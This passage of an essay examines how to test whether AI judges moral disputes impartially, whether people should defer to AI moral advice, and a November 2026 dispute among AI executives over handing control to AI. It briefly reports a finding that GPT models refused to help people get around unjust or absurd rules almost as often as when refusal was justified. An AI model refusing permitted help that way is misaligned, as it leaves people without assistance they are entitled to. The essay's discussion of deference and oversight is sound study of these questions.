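If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, this is 42%. But two answers to the colleague's version would differ 18% of the time, and two answers to the manager's version 48% of the time, an average of 33%. Only the extra 9 points come from the swap. In general, the extra reversals equal

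(p − q)²

so a large bias of 30 points produces surprisingly few of them. The tester should therefore also record which way the verdicts moved, and compare p and q directly.

People remember their first answer, so the tester would have to assign different people to each version at random. Suppose 90 of 100 people in the colleague's position say the report should name him, but only 60 of 100 in the manager's position do. If the AI's figures are 90 and 80, it is less partial than people in this dispute. One dispute is weak evidence, so the tester would want dozens. She should also give people something to gain, as in the mock lawsuits, because imagining a promotion is less tempting than being offered one.

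For an AI, the swaps would detect the known effects of who narrates a case and how it is worded. A tester could also add disputes between the AI's developer and a rival company, and swap the two companies' names.

Here is how four imaginary judges would do if each followed a simple rule:

| Judge's rule | Swap who is asking | Swap who comes first in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Side with whoever is asking | Verdict reverses | No change |
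| Side with whoever comes first | No change | Verdict reverses |
| Credit whoever wrote the report | No change | No change |
| Credit whoever had the idea | No change | No change |

The test rules out the first two judges, but it can't show which of the last two is right when they give opposite verdicts about the manager, because a judge can be perfectly consistent and always wrong.

The tester could also change something that ought to matter, for example by making the email contain only a minor suggestion. The judge who credits whoever had the idea would then change her verdict, while the one who credits the report's author would not. But keeping the same verdict counts against the second judge only if the source of an idea matters, which is what the two judges disagree about.

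Even the basic swap depends on the moral assumption that it makes no difference who is asking. Hardly anyone would deny this about credit for an idea. It would be more controversial in a test about whether a parent should save her own child before a stranger's, since a parent who reverses her verdict when the children are swapped may be right to do so.

Lazar and his colleagues tested coherence in a similar way, without deciding which values are correct. They wrote seven versions of each statement, with increasing amounts of a feature that clearly makes an outcome better or worse. As a good feature increases, a coherent model should choose the statement over a fixed alternative more often. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, which was lower than the researchers had expected. A model that had only been through pretraining scored 10%.

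### More moral by whose standard?

Lazar thinks today's systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". The computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff, in Scientific American, calls their moral reasoning "way better" than the average person's. Both claims are about reasoning, which Lazar distinguishes from being disposed to act well. He and his colleagues found that GPT models refused to help people get around unjust or absurd rules almost as often as they refused when refusal was justified.

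Biased people might still recognise moral judgement better than their own, much as participants in the experiment by Trouche and colleagues recognised bad arguments they had made themselves. The manager probably already accepts that people deserve credit for their ideas. If an AI applies that principle to her as strictly as she applies it to others, she can see that it has judged better by her own standard, even if she dislikes the result. People could therefore recognise that an AI is more moral without settling what morality ultimately requires.

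Sceptics reply that people don't share enough standards for a general ranking. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient who refuses treatment. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole theories. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that plans to improve people's morals with AI assume that moral expertise exists and that developers can put it into a machine. The tests have the same difficulty. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that they define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same kind of system.

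Lazar tries to avoid this problem by asking whether an answer is reasonable rather than objectively right. A reasonable answer is well argued and falls within the range that society accepts. That seems sensible for an assistant that serves people with different values, but it would be a poor way to recognise an AI whose morals were better than its society's. In a society that accepted slavery, an AI's condemnation of it might have fallen outside that range.

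Some moral judgements can be compared without a neutral standard for ranking every moral outlook, though the sceptics are right that no such standard exists. If an AI gives the same weight as the manager does to loyalty, fairness and everything else she cares about, but is less partial, contradicts itself less and overlooks fewer relevant facts, she has good reason to think that it judges better. If it is more even-handed but gives less weight to loyalty, the answer depends on how much loyalty matters, which she can't work out by counting reversed verdicts.

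## Should people defer to AI on moral questions?

Suppose the manager tests an AI on dozens of disputes like hers and finds that it judges them better than she does. Whether she should defer to it also depends on how much of the decision she hands over. She might ask for advice and then make up her own mind. She might delegate a task, such as writing the credits for the report, but keep the power to correct them. Or her company might give the AI authority, so that its decision binds her and her colleague even if they both object.

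Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone or something else holds it. The manager defers if her reason for concluding that she owes her colleague the credit is the AI's answer. If the AI's response prompts her to check for an email, and she reads it and sees for herself that the idea was his, she has taken advice without deferring.

### An adviser that applies the user's own values

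*The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes software that would help people live up to their own principles, which they often fail to do even when they mean well. Someone who cares about the environment may throw her cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of, and racist intuitions can distort the judgement of someone committed to equality.

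Giubilini and Savulescu model their proposed AI adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact, can keep them all in mind at once, and judges consistently, without self-interest or passion. No human is like this, but they think software could come closer. Unlike Firth's observer, the software would take its principles from the user, so its advice would have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". It could work out her principles by asking what she thinks is right in various situations.

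This would suit the manager well, because her principles are probably better than how she applies them. Before she mentioned her project, the adviser could ask her whether credit should go to the person who had an idea or the person who wrote it up. It could then apply her answer to her project as strictly as it would to anyone else's.

Software that follows its user's values will also follow bad ones. Giubilini and Savulescu would therefore build in some limits, chosen with the help of moral experts, so that the software wouldn't advise people to kill or steal, for example. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) adds that an adviser can hardly make people morally better if it only holds them to principles they already accept.

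Giubilini and Savulescu reply that unwelcome advice can make people rethink their principles. Someone who says she wants to do as much good as possible may learn that she should give away most of her income. She might then give more, or decide that she doesn't accept such a demanding principle.

The same freedom lets people avoid good advice. When the adviser tells the manager to name her colleague, she might switch to a rule that favours the report's author, and the adviser would then apply that rule consistently. It would help if the adviser reminded her of what she had said when she didn't yet know which rule would benefit her.

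### Does moral advice need someone behind it?

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam downloads an app that predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise, follows its advice and sleeps well.

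Sparrow finds this shallow, though he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate mortgage payments. If the mortgage app makes a mistake, its user can take comfort in having relied on good advice. But if Adam comes to think he shouldn't have let his father die, he will feel remorse for his own decision, whatever the app told him.

Sparrow also thinks moral advice gets much of its weight from the adviser's life. A woman who once had to make this choice about her own father can help Adam see what is at stake, while the same words from a glib stranger may mean little. She can stand behind what she says, and others can hold her responsible for it. A machine has no such life and can't feel remorse, so Sparrow thinks it can advise people only as a book can.

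Sparrow is right that "the app told me to" is a poor excuse, but the app's advice can still have value. If an AI asks the manager whether she has reread the email, the question is as useful as it would be from a wise friend. Sparrow accepts that facts and ethical theories can come from anyone, though he thinks such theoretical advice often fails to move people. Books can be very useful too, and an AI, unlike a book, can ask about her particular case.

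In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) extend the argument from moral advice to claims of any kind. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, they argue that to assert something is to take responsibility for it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't try to leave hasn't really asserted it. They conclude that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person accepts responsibility for it.

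This may seem too strict, since a thermometer gives us a reason to believe it is cold without taking responsibility for anything. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the thermometer's makers vouch for it. It is harder to say who vouches for an AI's verdict on a dispute its developers have never heard of. If the manager passes that verdict on to the board, she should be ready to defend it herself.

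### Right answers without understanding

Many philosophers object to moral deference even when the adviser is human. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, contrast it with deference about physics. Most people are happy to take a physicist's word about states of matter, but it seems odd to decide that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so.

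One explanation is that morality requires understanding as well as correct answers. If the manager names her colleague only because an AI told her to, she may not know what to do next time, if the idea comes out of a conversation instead. The only reason she can give him for her decision is that she followed instructions. Landes and colleagues list other objections from the literature, including that deference is inauthentic, that it isn't virtuous, and that people who defer contribute less to their community's moral thinking.

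These objections mostly concern what deference does to the manager, but it also affects her colleague. If she has to send the report today and the AI is more likely to be right, he would probably prefer that she credit him now and understand why later. Someone who insists on understanding every moral point for herself can also use that as an excuse to ignore advice she doesn't like.

The concern about understanding is stronger when people defer habitually. *AI Moral Enhancement* distinguishes AI that supplements people's moral reasoning from AI that replaces it, and criticises proposals that treat the AI as a self-contained oracle. According to the paper, these proposals overlook that people have so far improved morally by arguing with each other. An AI that gave its reasons and invited objections would fit into that process better than one that only gave verdicts, if people paid attention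 to the reasons.

### People distrust AI advice and follow it anyway

The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, such as harming a few people for the greater good, and they expected AI to give more of this advice than humans. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a person.

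Landes and colleagues measured whether advice changed people's answers to everyday dilemmas. In their first study, 189 people in the UK considered questions such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed price of $200 or to someone online for $300. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a doctorate. On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants considered the philosopher more reliable than the AI, but the advice was about equally persuasive whichever one they thought had written it.

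In the second study, 490 people first saw an AI answer other questions either well or absurdly. The absurd AI, for example, told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to hold daily sessions of interpretive dance. People thought much less of the absurd AI, but its later, sensible-looking advice about a dilemma changed their answers as much as the same advice from the good AI.

The third study tested whether an AI's reasons affect how much people follow its advice. The AI recommended the selfish option to 663 people, giving some of them plausible reasons, some no reasons and some absurd ones, such as that a laptop might become sentient and feel underappreciated. With plausible reasons or none, the average answer became about 8 points more selfish, and the difference between these two groups wasn't significant. Absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous, though the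 researchers hadn't predicted this.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer when advice "seems good enough". That fits the results, but the reasons for selling a laptop at a higher price are fairly obvious. People who got only the recommendation could easily have thought of the extra $100 themselves, so the study doesn't show that they would ignore a good reason that hadn't occurred to them. A stronger test would use reasons that few people think of on their own.

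Most participants said the AI hadn't affected their answers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied that the position of the stockings had affected which pair they chose. Distrusting AI may therefore do little to protect people from its influence.

### How much is a second opinion worth?

Suppose the manager is wrong in 20% of yes-or-no cases and an AI is wrong in 15%. How much the AI's agreement should reassure her depends on whether they tend to be wrong about the same cases. The table shows the results for 100 cases if their errors are independent, and if both are wrong in 12 of the same cases.

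| | Independent errors | 12 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 77 |
| Only the manager wrong | 17 | 8 |
| Only the AI wrong | 12 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 12 |

With independent errors, they agree in 71 cases and are wrong in 3 of those, or about 4%. With 12 shared errors, they agree in 89 cases and are wrong in 12 of those, or about 13%. In general, if she errs at rate h, the AI errs at rate a and they are both wrong at rate s, the share of their agreements that are wrong is

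s / (1 − h − a + 2s)

Language models learn from human writing and ratings, so they probably share some of people's errors. The manager can add more by the way she asks. If she leaves out her colleague's email, the AI may make the same mistake she does, even if its training gave it no bias.

When a person and an AI share more errors, their agreement is less reassuring, but with these numbers their disagreement is stronger evidence that the AI is right. The AI is right in 59% of disagreements if their errors are independent (17 of 29) and in 73% if they share 12 errors (8 of 11).

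If she always defers to the AI, she is wrong in 15% of cases, whether their errors are independent or shared. She can do better by keeping the answers they agree on and taking the rest to a third person. If that person gets 90% of the disputed cases right, her error rate falls to about 6% with independent errors. With shared errors it falls only to about 13%, because she and the AI more often make the same mistake, and the third person never sees those cases.

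She could also defer selectively. Suppose her own interests are at stake in a quarter of the cases, and she is wrong in 50% of those and 10% of the others, which still averages 20%. If the AI is wrong 15% of the time in both kinds of case, she should follow it when her interests are at stake and trust herself otherwise. She would then be wrong about 11% of the time (0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 10%), less often than either of them alone. She can sort the cases by asking who would benefit, which doesn't require much insight into her motives.

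*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that people should weigh an AI's output as part of their total evidence. That seems right, because the manager may remember a conversation that left no written record. But self-deception could lead her to remember such conversations mainly when the AI sides with her colleague. She would do better to write down what she knows before she sees the AI's answer.

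### Choosing an adviser who agrees

People can also deceive themselves by choosing whom to ask. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisers in eight everyday dilemmas. The researchers first measured each person's values with a questionnaire. One adviser recommended the decision those values favoured and gave reasons based on them. Another recommended the same decision for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite decision.

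People chose the third adviser most often, 40% of the time. This is encouraging if it means they wanted someone who shared their values to challenge them. But in the study's example, a parent who puts family first has to choose between a promotion and more time with her children. The third adviser tells her to take the promotion, because the extra money is how she will care for them. If she secretly wants the promotion, this advice gives her an excuse to take it.

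The researchers used the questionnaire to infer which decision people favoured, but people may have wanted to make a different one. Their choices of adviser therefore don't show whether they were looking for a challenge or an excuse. To find out, researchers could first ask people which option tempted them, then see whether they preferred an adviser who recommended it.

Having several AIs to choose from makes this problem worse. Suppose the right answer is to name the colleague, and each of three AIs gets this wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others. If the manager keeps asking until one of them lets her take the credit, she will succeed 39% of the time (1 − 0.85³). The same independence that makes it useful to compare all the answers also makes it easier for her to find one she likes. She could avoid this by agreeing with her colleague in advance on which AI to ask and what to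 ask it.

Park and colleagues also found that people were more willing to take advice than to delegate. For new tasks, people rejected all three advisers 12% of the time when seeking advice, but 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so people might delegate more readily when doing so saves them an hour of work.

### Is there a duty to hand decisions over?

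When a decision affects other people, the decision-maker's mistakes can harm them. Some people conclude that because humans are fallible, they have a duty to let AI make certain decisions. For example, if a judge gives unfair sentences more often than an AI would, defendants suffer because she insists on deciding for herself.

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, published in the journal Philosophy of AI, Susienka (2026) argues that people should not defer to AI on at least some high-stakes moral decisions. She first doubts that AI can be neutral, because people choose its data and goals. For instance, a bank may prefer a system that rejects many reliable borrowers to one that accepts a few unreliable ones. But she intends her main argument to hold even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts.

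Susienka thinks a person facing a long prison sentence deserves a decision from someone who understands what it means for that person's life and takes responsibility for it. She calls this "bearing the moral weight", and a judge who just reads out an AI's verdict doesn't do it, even if the verdict is correct. She also worries that citizens who leave such decisions to machines will stop feeling responsible for their laws and stop asking whether they are just. She concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in some cases, and that the public should debate which ones.

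This right could do serious harm. If human judges wrongly imprison 20 of every 1,000 defendants and an AI would wrongly imprison 15, five more people lose their freedom so that a human can decide. They might not think that the judge's sense of responsibility justified their imprisonment.

Susienka doubts that the compromise of having judges decide with the AI's help would be enough, because they would be under pressure to accept what it recommends. She cites the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. Courts could reduce the pressure by having judges write down their own decision before they see the AI's. This would take more time, but it would keep the judges' errors more independent of the AI's.

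The argument from fallibility also leaves out the option of asking another person. The manager is a poor judge of her own dispute, so her colleague might well prefer an AI's verdict to hers, but prefer the verdict of a fair-minded person from another department to either.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should hand over to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote on 22 November that people shouldn't accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that curing cancer in exchange for all future "agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch".

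On 25 November, Axios published Mills's report about Anthropic employees who expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI. The report presented Wang's and Altman's remarks as criticism of that view, though neither had named Anthropic. It said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if humans made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

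Amodei denied that he wanted people to surrender free will. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he opposed letting AI govern but thought it clearly desirable in many cases to let it do things like drive cars or design cancer drugs. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. The Straits Times noted that Amodei didn't address his own earlier remarks, and Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report.

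Castro points out that the executives' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei said that efficiency could not justify rule by AI, just as it could not justify autocracy. Meanwhile, all their companies are building systems that do more and more work without human help.

Amodei's distinction between governing and doing a task is useful, but "life-critical" decisions can fall on either side of it. Braking to avoid a pedestrian is a task that everyone wants done well, and accident statistics are a good reason to let a machine do it. Deciding which of two patients gets the last bed in intensive care means exercising authority over them. The patients can reasonably ask who chose the rule and how to appeal, even if the AI applies it perfectly. Similarly, being able to run a city better than its elected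 mayor doesn't make someone the mayor.

An AI can also gain authority gradually as people delegate more tasks to it, without anyone deciding that it should. The manager's company might let an AI draft its reports, then assess its staff, then recommend promotions, while managers approve everything without reading it. To find out whether the managers are still deciding anything, the company could slip in a few clearly wrong proposals and see how many they approve. Counting how often managers change the AI's proposals may not be enough, because a low number might only mean that the proposals are good.
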